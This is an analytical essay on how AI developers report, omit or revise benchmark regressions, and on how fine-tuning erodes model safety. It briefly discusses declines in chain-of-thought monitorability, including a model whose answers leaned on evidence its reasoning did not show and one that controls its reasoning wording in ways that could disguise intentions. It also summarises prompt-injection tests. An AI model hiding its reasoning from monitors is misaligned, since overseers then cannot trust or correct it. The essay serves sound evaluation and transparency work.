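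OpenAI gave the same reasons in the GPT-5.5 card, where it omitted the tests. Omitting them with stated reasons would satisfy CONSORT. But the mismatches between monitor and grader presumably existed when GPT-5 Thinking scored well, so they can't explain the fall unless the new model also behaved differently. OpenAI updated this part of the GPT-5.4 card on 24 April 2026, the day after it published the GPT-5.5 card, and didn't note what it had changed. Readers of the updated card therefore can't tell whether OpenAI announced its decision to omit the tests before or after acting on it.

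OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.5 had regressed on two other monitorability tests, both involving health questions, and called both regressions genuine. This suggests that it wasn't simply removing bad news. In one test, GPT-5.5's answers leaned towards a patient's own diagnosis even though its reasoning didn't visibly cite that diagnosis as evidence.

OpenAI listed Astra's decline in monitorability, a large safety regression, among the seven main safety findings on the first page of the system card. It also described the decline in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the problem is that Astra can control the wording of its reasoning, which might help a model disguise its intentions. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about wording 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause.

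Other regressions are harder to follow. In March, GPT-5.4 got slightly worse at resisting prompt injection through function calls, where malicious instructions are hidden in a tool's output. In the GPT-5.5 card's description of the prompt-injection test, OpenAI mentioned only attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. In August it added stronger attacks through search and function calls. In September it retired all of these tests as saturated and replaced them with an automated attacker it had introduced with GPT-5.6. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in the new test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so this test may soon need replacing too. OpenAI explained the September change, but a reader would have to compare four cards to trace what happened to the March regression.

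HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, survived with a new scoring rule. GPT-5.4 launched with 62.6%, just below GPT-5.2's 63.3%, and fell from 42.0% to 40.1% on the hard subset. OpenAI disclosed both falls. Because long answers can pick up extra marks, it began adjusting scores for length with GPT-5.5:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length in characters − 2,000) / 500

OpenAI also updated its version of the test and recalculated the older models' scores, which cut GPT-5.4's raw score from 62.6% to 55.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4%, a gain of 2.7 points on the same version. Compared with GPT-5.4's launch score, it would have looked like a fall of 4.2 points, so OpenAI was right to recalculate the old score.

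The updated test made one earlier regression look worse. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points below GPT-5.2 on the hard subset. That gap grew to 8.6 points in the recalculated raw scores, or 5.2 after the length adjustment. In its written summary, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had gained 2.4 points over GPT-5.4 on that subset. The table shows that GPT-5.5 still scored 3.2 points below the original GPT-5, but OpenAI didn't mention this in the summary.

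GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, also regressed on HealthBench, scoring 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and 3.0 lower on the hard subset. OpenAI said the new model's answers were about 45% shorter, which put them outside the range it had used to calibrate its length adjustment. Without the adjustment, the overall drop was 8.5 points. GPT-6 Sol gained 0.3 points on HealthBench Professional, a newer test that OpenAI had already recommended as more informative. That recommendation appeared in Astra's card 19 days before GPT-6 Sol's results were published, though OpenAI may have seen the results by then. OpenAI published the scores on every version of the test, so readers don't have to rely on the one it recommended.

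### Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 on long documents

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had a much larger capability regression on MRCR, a test in which the model must retrieve one of several near-identical items hidden in a very long conversation. With eight items and about 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% and Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%. At a million tokens, the score fell from 78.3% to 32.2%, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

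Anthropic published these results in the system card, along with smaller regressions. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7%. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, suggests that Opus 4.6 got its high MRCR score by using a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, Opus 4.7 may not have lost the underlying ability, but this doesn't help customers much, since they can't give it the old budget either.

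The text of the launch post doesn't mention MRCR. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was better than Opus 4.6 "across a range of benchmarks", and quoted an early tester who praised "the most consistent long-context performance of any model we tested". The tester was describing a different benchmark and may well have been right about it, but a customer who read only the post would have had no reason to expect trouble with long documents. Anthropic did disclose one safety regression in the post: the model was more likely to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances.

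Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in a reply on X that the company had kept MRCR in the card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out. He objected that the test works by piling up distractors, which isn't how people use long documents. Anthropic preferred GraphWalks, which makes a model follow links through a long list of connected nodes, and planned to use it for future models. It had already left MRCR out of the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

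Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 already had sections on both tests, so GraphWalks wasn't a replacement found after the score fell. The timing of the Mythos card is weaker evidence, because it came out only about a week before Opus 4.7, when Anthropic probably already knew how Opus 4.7 had done. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that result influenced the decision.

Anthropic reported the result in full, which would satisfy CONSORT. Under CONSORT, the card should also give the reasons, since few customers will look for them in a reply on social media. If Anthropic sticks to its plan, readers of its cards also won't learn whether later models recover on MRCR.

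Other developers still use the test. OpenAI, which created this version of MRCR, includes it in the September launch post for Astra. The post reports 100.0% for Astra and 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, with dashes instead of scores for the Claude models. The company that considers the test unrealistic is the one whose model did badly on it. Both companies may be sincere, but readers can't learn much about a benchmark's quality from a developer whose model has just been scored on it.

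### Figures that changed after launch

OpenAI published the Astra launch post on 3 September 2026, took it down, put it back about two hours later, and kept changing the numbers. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The last column below comes from the post as it stood on 5 September.

| Figure | First version | Later version | 5 September |
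|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

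On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score, which briefly doubled Astra's lead from 9.8 points to 19.6. Forlini also found a score of 83% for Fable 5.1 on 4 September, so Fable 5.1's score changed three times in about two days and ended at its original value.

Several changes did not favour Astra. Both Claude models' scores rose on HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI had run the tests itself. Another change raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for exploiting recent software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%. Astra's 39.0% was then about 3.4 times its predecessor's score, down from about 7.1 times. OpenAI would be unlikely to have made these changes if it were only trying to flatter its new model.

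OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. This explanation is plausible for FrontierMath, where the scores fit a test of about 41 problems and Fable 5.1's ten-point drop would amount to four of them. It is less convincing for the hallucination rates, which fell together for both models and then returned exactly to their first values. That looks more like a change of method that OpenAI later reversed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" of this benchmark, not even the number of test items.

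The explanations for the exploit score are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer figure for them. But in the footnote it later added, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, which real customers wouldn't face, so 5.5% would be too low. The table still has 5.5%, but the footnote gives both numbers.

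The post explains a changed figure only in that footnote, and it has no change log. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and its settings are often still shifting in the final days. He wants developers to say what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score, which is essentially CONSORT's rule.

Developers already do this in their longer documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a dated list of edits, like the one in the Fable 5 card, that shows the old wording beside the new. In the Opus 4.7 launch post, Anthropic said it had raised Opus 4.6's score on a cybersecurity test from 66.6 to 73.8 after improving the harness. The revision made Opus 4.7's gain 7.2 points smaller than it would have been against the old score.

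OpenAI's system card for Astra also has a dated log. On 22 September, OpenAI recorded there that it had revised Astra's HealthBench values to correct a misconfiguration. The entry would be much more useful if it included the old values. The launch post gave 63.4% for HealthBench Professional on 5 September and the corrected card gives 64.7%, but a reader would need both documents to notice the change.

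### What disclosure costs

Disclosing an awkward result can bring a developer a worse headline than keeping quiet. OpenAI stated in a footnote that it had run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with its own harness and two changed settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, published scores of 99.9% with that harness and 62.7% with the standard one. The Next Web (2026) initially reported the 99.9% beside the predecessor's 7.8%, then ran a follow-up titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline reads like an exposé, although OpenAI had disclosed the harness and the foundation had published both scores. Even the lower score was well above that of any other publicly available model.

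Anthropic got a kinder response to the MRCR result from some users. In one online discussion, a commenter appreciated the company's openness and planned to handle long texts differently with the new model. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* advises developers to check the MRCR result before they switch any system that retrieves information from large collections of documents. Disclosure is useful because people who know about a regression can work around it or stay with the old model. The developer gains some goodwill but may lose sales of the upgrade.

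A developer that leaves out a result usually gets neither press coverage nor thanks. The changes to the Astra post became news because archived copies existed, and the Llama 4 affair did because outsiders could test the released model. An unpublished score leaves no earlier version to compare. In the Astra launch table, OpenAI gives Astra 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, below the 63.6% to 65.0% of three Claude models, but shows only a dash for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporters can't tell from the table whether Astra improved or regressed, so they have very little to write about.

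## Do fine-tune cards say when fine-tuning has made a model less safe?

When a company's launch table has a dash in place of a score, the company may well have the score, but for a fine-tune the score often doesn't exist. Many fine-tunes come from individuals or small teams who wanted a model to write better code or call software tools, and who probably stopped testing once it did. Few of their cards mention safety, most likely because nobody tested for it.

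### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

A chatbot learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. The developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, then on curated examples of good answers, including refusals. Fine-tuning adds another round of examples and can change the same internal weights that produce the refusals. If the new examples are all questions with helpful answers, the training does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to refuse and may weaken it.

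Researchers explain this erosion in different ways. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old behaviour as it learns something new. In its experiments, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code made both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B easier to attack. Other researchers blame particular features of the new data, or its resemblance to the data used for safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which reviews these explanations, notes that harmless examples get past the filters that catch toxic training data, so someone who screens the data will find nothing wrong and have no obvious reason to suspect the model.

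### How large is the loss?

How much safety a model loses varies widely, even with the same training data. Three research teams got very different results from training models on all or part of Alpaca, a general-purpose set of about 52,000 instructions and answers.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own safety-trained version of Llama 2 7B because developers rarely publish their safety data. It had a harmfulness score of 3.3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the score to 32.3%, and fine-tuning on summaries of chat messages raised it to 29.7%. The scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test of 300 prompts. If so, fine-tuning on Alpaca increased the number of harmful responses from 10 to 97, far more than chance would explain.

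*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect from the same data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has Meta's safety training, on six datasets, then measured how often three automated attacks got a harmful response. They also ran ordinary capability tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
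|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8 | 68.0 | 75.7 |
| Alpaca | 20.4 | 67.9 | 75.9 |
| Engineering | 20.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| Legal | 21.7 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5 | 67.1 | 75.5 |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Pandey and colleagues describe the legal and cybersecurity models as more vulnerable than the original, but these increases could easily be noise. The percentages fit a test of 80 prompts per attack, so each increase amounts to seven more successes in 240 attempts. The increases from the harmful datasets are real. In the worst case, attack success more than tripled while the mathematics score rose slightly and the general-knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points, so those two capability tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

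The two teams used different models and tests. Pandey and colleagues also stopped training once the model's error reached a set level, which may have limited the damage. Whatever the reason, knowing that a fine-tune used Alpaca isn't enough to tell how much safety it lost, so its maker would have to test it.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B separately on two general-purpose datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from versions of each that excluded safety-related questions. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and saved a snapshot after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs, this produced 150 snapshots. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories,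 and counted how many each model fulfilled. The share rose substantially for both models, whichever dataset was used for fine-tuning.

In the extra runs, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less harm, so they attribute most of the loss of safety to the new content rather than to the process of fine-tuning. However, they describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the Hugging Face pages for the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, some of the apparent loss may come from models learning to follow requests of any kind, rather than losing refusals they once had. That would also explain why Llama learned little from its own answers.

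Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning does more damage when the new data resemble the original safety data. They trained models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to Alpaca or the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. The harmfulness scores were 44.7% for the most similar examples and 39.7% for the least similar, a gap that could be chance. The 10.33-point difference they highlight comes from models with an added defence. The least similar examples gave the safest model on both harmless tasks, so similarity may increase the damage, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most people who fine-tune a model can't see its safety data, so they couldn't use this finding.

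People who fine-tune models can reduce the loss of safety once they know about it. When Hsiung and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning fell from 32.3% to 21.7% with one method and to 3.7% with another.

### What the cards contain

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) has the most relevant count. Han and Takahashi used a January 2026 snapshot to collect 2,688 models on Hugging Face derived from four popular small models. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each card. It found the task and the training method each in 82% of the cards, the dataset in 28%, and any safety-related aim or measure in 11% (147). Of 2,322 cards for derivatives of the larger Llama 3.1 8B, 14% had a safety note.

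Even 11% is a generous estimate, because it leaves out the discarded cards. If none of those had a safety note, the share of all 2,688 models would be 5.5%. A card could also count as having a safety note without reporting a safety test, let alone a comparison with the base model. Some of the cards that counted were for models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals and said so.

Other counts cover Hugging Face models in general, and their results depend heavily on what they count. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract standard fields from model pages. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) and *Learning From the Best* (2026) relied on people reading the cards.

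| Source | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk field | 9.8% |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | 500 cards | Any information about evaluation | About 26% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards of varied types | A safety evaluation, often superficial | About 65% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
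| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* | 500 most-downloaded models | Any of a long list of keywords | 75% |

The highest and lowest figures are unreliable. The keyword list behind the 75% includes "capabilities", "availability" and "ecosystem", so a card could qualify just by describing what the model can do. The software behind the 9.8% didn't find an evaluation metric for any of the 97,940 models, so it clearly misses things. The 65% and 67% come from samples of only 100 and 18 cards, neither limited to fine-tunes. None of these counts measures how many cards compare a fine-tune's safety with its base model's.

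Older figures were also low. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had exactly the same risk text as one of 2,672 other cards. A copied warning may be better than none, but one copied from the base model's card describes the model before fine-tuning.

### Eleven fine-tunes put to the test

Han and Takahashi then tested some published fine-tunes against the safety-trained versions of their base models. They chose the fine-tunes by hand, including some with safety notes on their cards, some without, and some that were intentionally unsafe, so the averages don't describe a typical fine-tune. The table shows the change from the base model in points on a 100-point scale, where a minus sign always means worse.

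| Fine-tune | Safety note in card | Safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | |
| Conversation, trained on content-safety data | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Function calling, version 2 | No | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Coding | No | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Cyber-threat assessment | Yes | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Refusals deliberately removed | Yes | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
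| Function calling, version 0.1 | Yes | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Step-by-step instructions | No | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **From Qwen3 1.7B** | | | | |
| Competitive programming | No | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Trained on harmful data | No | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Content moderation | Yes | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Function calling | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Eight of the eleven fine-tuned models became less safe, but the safety notes on their cards are a poor guide to which ones. The model with the largest loss of safety was trained on content-safety data and had a safety note on its card, while the Llama model that became safer had no such note.

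Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group. That average includes Meta's own model from before its instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune of the safer version. The seven fine-tunes lost an average of 3.1 points. The Qwen group became slightly safer on average, but only because of the function-calling model, which gained 18.5 points on safety and became far more likely to refuse harmless requests. If its card gave only the safety score, readers wouldn't learn about the added refusals.

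The test may also miss some of the harm. The model with its refusals removed scored only 1.9 points lower than the base model, so either the removal barely worked or the test isn't very sensitive to it. Han and Takahashi also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some losses in safety.

All eleven models also lost general ability, by up to 16.9 points. Someone who tested the programming model only on programming could have missed both this loss and the fall in safety.

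### Mostly unmeasured, not withheld

Most people who publish a fine-tune probably have no safety result to withhold, whereas researchers who leave an unfavourable outcome out of a trial report have usually measured it.

The evidence on whether fine-tune cards disclose safety losses is indirect. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Among derived models, they found this wording only for fine-tunes and adapters (small add-ons to a model), and they suspect that it comes from the training software. If nobody ran a safety test, that software had no safety result to include in the card.

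The gaps in Han and Takahashi's census also look more like neglect than concealment. Only 28% of the cards named the training data, which the person who did the training must know. Some developers may have left it out because they were worried about copyright, but many probably just didn't bother. Makers of models with fewer refusals often advertise this because their users want it, so they have little reason to hide a result that would embarrass a large company.

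None of this rules out withholding in a particular case, since the card would look the same either way.

Companies are more likely to have results that they don't publish. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, the log showed that OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating the new model against its usage policies before enabling it. The log marked the evaluation complete but gave no score, so OpenAI had a safety result that it left out of the customer's log. This is closer to withholding, although the model was private and had no public card.

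On average, the GPT-4o-mini fine-tunes fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original model, whereas fine-tunes of the open models fulfilled more. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards, but they couldn't tell what these were. But some of the GPT-4o-mini fine-tunes' responses were more toxic than any they had seen from the original.

Argilla, which made both Llama function-calling models in the table, is a less clear case. It made safety part of the training for version 0.1, and that card has a safety note. The card for version 2 has no such note, and that model lost 5.7 points on safety, compared with 1.1 for version 0.1. NVIDIA's card for a Llama model that checks content for safety also has a note, as the model's purpose would suggest. These few examples suggest that companies, like individuals, document safety when improving it is among their aims. But a missing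 result is more suspicious if the company routinely runs safety tests.

Requiring people to publish every result they have would catch a company that hides a bad score, but it wouldn't reveal regressions that nobody measured. For those, it would help more if training software that already writes the card also ran a short safety test on the base model and the fine-tune by default. This would probably take little extra compute. Each of Fraser and colleagues' full training runs went through about 73,000 examples, while running their 440 test prompts five times on both models would take 4,400 responses.

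### Why one before-and-after score isn't enough

A default test would need repeated runs, because small changes in setup can noticeably change a fine-tune's safety score. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, Llama models trained on Dolly with identical data and settings fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. The models were tested on the same 440 requests, so the choice of test questions can't explain the difference.

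This variation matters most for general claims about a dataset or training method. A researcher who trained one model on Dolly and one on Alpaca could easily mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between datasets. A fine-tune card only needs to describe one snapshot, but another model made in the same way may not be equally safe.

Repeated tests of a single snapshot also gave different results, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One model rebuked a user for requesting an insult about Asian students, but wrote a xenophobic one on another attempt. Raising the temperature setting from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of unsafe requests that the Llama models fulfilled, but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Someone could therefore make a Llama fine-tune look safer by testing it at 0 and comparing it with a base-model score obtained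 at 0.7.

A model can comply with an unsafe request without producing a harmful response. Asked for political insults to use on a relative, one fine-tuned Llama model made a bland remark about the economy, while a Mistral model produced a list of abuse. SORRY-Bench counted both responses as failures. Fraser and colleagues recommend measuring how harmful the responses are as well as how often the model refuses.

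The amount of testing a card needs depends on the size of the change. One run of each model is enough to show a jump from 3% to 32% on 300 prompts, but a maker who relies on one run to report a change of two or three points on 80 prompts as a loss or an improvement is probably reporting noise. A useful card would give the average and range of several runs for both models under the same settings. The base model's published score can't replace those runs, because its developer may have used a different harness.

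### A safety checklist for open-weight models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposed a standard safety card in 2026. It is meant for models whose weights anyone can download, and it asks about regressions much more directly than the original model card did. One group of tick-boxes covers safety testing after a change to the model. It includes these two items:

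- "Safety properties compared to base model (if applicable)"
- "Regression testing for safety degradation performed"

The form also has a table for recording how the model behaved when people made harmful requests directly, reworded them, presented them as fiction, built up to them over several turns or tried to get around the safeguards. The developer can enter the number of test prompts, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the responses. A separate section is for listing what the developer did not evaluate or tested too little. If the developer filled it in honestly, readers could tell whether a regression was missing from the card because it was never measured or because it was withheld.

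Under the template's instructions, the original developer's safety results apply only to the original release, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card. Fine-tuners may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word. They should repeat the safety tests, or at least spot-check the main scenarios, even if the change seems minor, and state which parts of the old card still hold.

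The proposed form puts most of the work on the people least likely to do it. Half of the cards that Laufer and colleagues examined had about 240 words or fewer, and the form has nine sections, with questions about training data, feedback methods and legal terms. Many hobbyists would probably leave it blank or let software fill in what it can. According to the proposal, too many questions can defeat the purpose of a disclosure form, and hosting sites could check the cards or give well-documented models more prominence.

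The tick-boxes also record only that someone ran a test. A developer could find a 20-point loss of safety, truthfully tick both boxes and leave out the scores, because the benchmark section is optional. The template's designers think it is more important to know where a model came from and what shaped its behaviour. That information is useful, but as the different results with Alpaca show, users can't work out from it how much safety a particular fine-tune has lost. They would also need the form to require scores for both the original model and the fine-tune on the same test.

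## How often do regressions go unreported, and how could anyone find out?

No published study appears to have measured how often AI developers leave regressions out of their release documents. Surveys of releases can't show whether a missing score was bad, but auditors could find out by combining COMPare's method with reruns of the missing tests.

### What published scores can reveal

Two papers have looked for signs of selective reporting without running the missing tests. Ho and colleagues used their formula for estimating a model's capability from its benchmark scores to compare two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later. At least one of eight major developers had reported scores on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, and none had reported scores on the ten in the second. If developers reported mainly flattering scores, models should look more capable on the first group. They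 looked more capable by only 0.12 units, less than three months of progress at the pace the paper estimates. Between 10% and 37% of random splits of the benchmarks gave a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result provides little evidence about regressions. A benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight developers had ever published a score on it. If a developer published a score for one model and dropped the benchmark when the next model did worse, the benchmark would still count as reported. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could also miss a moderate effect.

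Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried a method that economists use when they see only some outcomes, such as the wages of people who have jobs. The method fits one equation for whether a result gets reported and another for the result itself, then estimates the correlation ρ between the unexplained parts of the two equations. A positive ρ would mean that unexpectedly good results are more likely to be reported.

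The method needs an instrument, something that affects whether a result is reported but not the result itself. Howe had none for the benchmark tables collected by the site Papers with Code, and 8 of 13 fits ended at ρ = 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. Other estimates conflicted, with 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe presents these results as a warning about the method, not as an estimate of selective reporting. Page limits or benchmark release dates might serve as instruments in future, but for now, running the missing tests is more promising.

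### Auditing a release step by step

An audit of AI releases could follow these steps:

1. Choose the releases in advance, along with the smallest fall that will count as a regression. Save every release document on launch day.
2. List every benchmark that the predecessor's release documents reported, including scores for separate categories.
3. Search all the new model's release documents and mark each benchmark on the list as reported again, replaced with a reason, replaced without one, or absent.
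4. Run the benchmarks that have no score for the new model on both models, using one harness and the same settings.
5. Count the falls among the reported and the unreported results.

The list should include category scores because an average can hide a large fall. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored models on nine aspects of emotional support. With GPT-5, the score for holding back from giving advice fell by 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss.

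The third step requires some judgement. If a developer gives its reasons only on social media, as Anthropic did with the MRCR test, a strict auditor would record that the release documents gave no reason. Auditors should decide how to code such cases before they start and have a second person check the coding, as COMPare did.

They also need to rerun the predecessor, even though its old score is public. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond came close to developers' own figures, but not all reruns do. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites outside researchers who measured 65.2% for a Gemini model on a general-knowledge test where Google had reported 71.8%. Mixing the two sources could produce a false regression of more than six points.

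Even a shared harness may suit one model better than the other. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models as judges of search results and counted the cases that an older version got right and a newer one got wrong. For nearly all the model families, one prompt produced much higher rates of these regressions than another. Auditors should therefore try more than one reasonable prompt and report the results for each.

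### A worked example

In this invented example, auditors examine ten releases whose predecessors' documents reported 200 benchmarks in total. The new documents report 130 of these again, 13 with worse scores, and omit the other 70.

Before any reruns, the auditors can only say that between 0% and 84% of regressions went unreported. The share is 0% if none of the 70 missing scores fell. If all of them fell, there were 13 + 70 = 83 regressions, and 70 of them, or 84%, went unreported.

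The auditors then pick 40 of the 70 absent benchmarks at random and run them on both models. The new model does worse on 14 of them, or 35%. If the same share holds for all 70, about 24.5 regressions went unreported. Adding the 13 reported ones would give 37.5 regressions, of which 65% went unreported.

| | Reported again | Absent (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fell | 13 | 24.5 | 37.5 |
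| Score improved | 117 | 45.5 | 162.5 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

For simplicity, the table counts every score that didn't fall as an improvement. The odds that the developers reported an improvement were 117 to 45.5, or 2.57, and the odds that they reported a fall were 13 to 24.5, or 0.53. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.8, slightly above the range of 2.2 to 4.7 found for significant outcomes in clinical trials.

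These figures are uncertain because the auditors reran only 40 of the 70 absent benchmarks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 71% for the unreported share. If the auditors had rerun whichever 40 they could obtain, rather than a random sample, the other 30 might be very different. The share could then be as low as 52%, if scores fell on none of the 30, or as high as 77%, if scores fell on all of them.

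The odds ratio is less certain, with an interval from about 2 to 12. That interval is too narrow because it treats the 200 benchmarks as independent, although they come from ten releases. One release with many regressions and a very short launch table could produce much of the effect. Auditing more releases would help more than adding benchmarks from the same ten.

### Innocent explanations for a high odds ratio

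An odds ratio of 4.8 would show that regressions were reported less often than improvements, but developers could produce this pattern without hiding anything.

Saturated benchmarks are one possible cause. Suppose both models score near the maximum on 20 of the 40 rerun benchmarks. The remaining differences on those 20 are mostly noise, so about half of the scores will fall, which would account for 10 of the 14 regressions. Without those benchmarks, the new model would have done worse on 4 of the other 20. Assuming none of the reported benchmarks was saturated, the odds ratio drops to (117/13) / (16/4), or 2.25, with an interval from about 0.7 to 7.7. The evidence of selective reporting would be weak.

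Setting a minimum size for a regression would remove many of these chance falls. Such small differences are common. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be statistically significant, even before allowing for developers testing several variants in private. One of the three remaining leads would lose its significance if the developer had tried just three variants.

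The developers' harness could also explain the gap. The 13 reported regressions come from the developers' own tests, while the 14 unreported ones come from the auditors' reruns. If developers tune their harness to get the highest scores from a new model, they will find fewer regressions than an outsider would on the same benchmarks. To check this, the auditors should also rerun, say, 40 of the 130 reported benchmarks. If the new model does worse on about 4 of them, the harness isn't the explanation. If it does worse on 14, reported and unreported scores fell equally often, and the apparent bias disappears.

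Even after these checks, the auditors wouldn't know whether the developer had ever seen the missing scores. A company that loses interest in long documents may stop training its models to handle them and, at about the same time, stop testing that ability. The score would fall and the benchmark would disappear from the table without anyone at the company having seen the result. The auditors would count this as an unreported regression, which is useful for customers to know about, but it would belong with the results the developer never measured.

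Showing that a developer withheld a score requires evidence that the score existed at launch, such as the company's test logs. A later release document might provide a clue if it includes the older model's missing score in a comparison with its successor, but the developer may have run that test only after the older model's release.

### The July 2026 audit of open models

The nearest published work, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), reran tests on successive models but didn't check what their developers had reported. It covered three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all of which anyone can download. It used five tests of truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals, with three prompts for each.

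Four model lines, each compared on five tests across two steps between generations, give 40 changes in score, of which 19 (47.5%) were drops. The average size of a change, up or down, was 8.0 points, while chance alone would have produced about 2.2. The average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when the team left out any one test or model line, and it was 7.7 points for the steps in which the model's size stayed the same.

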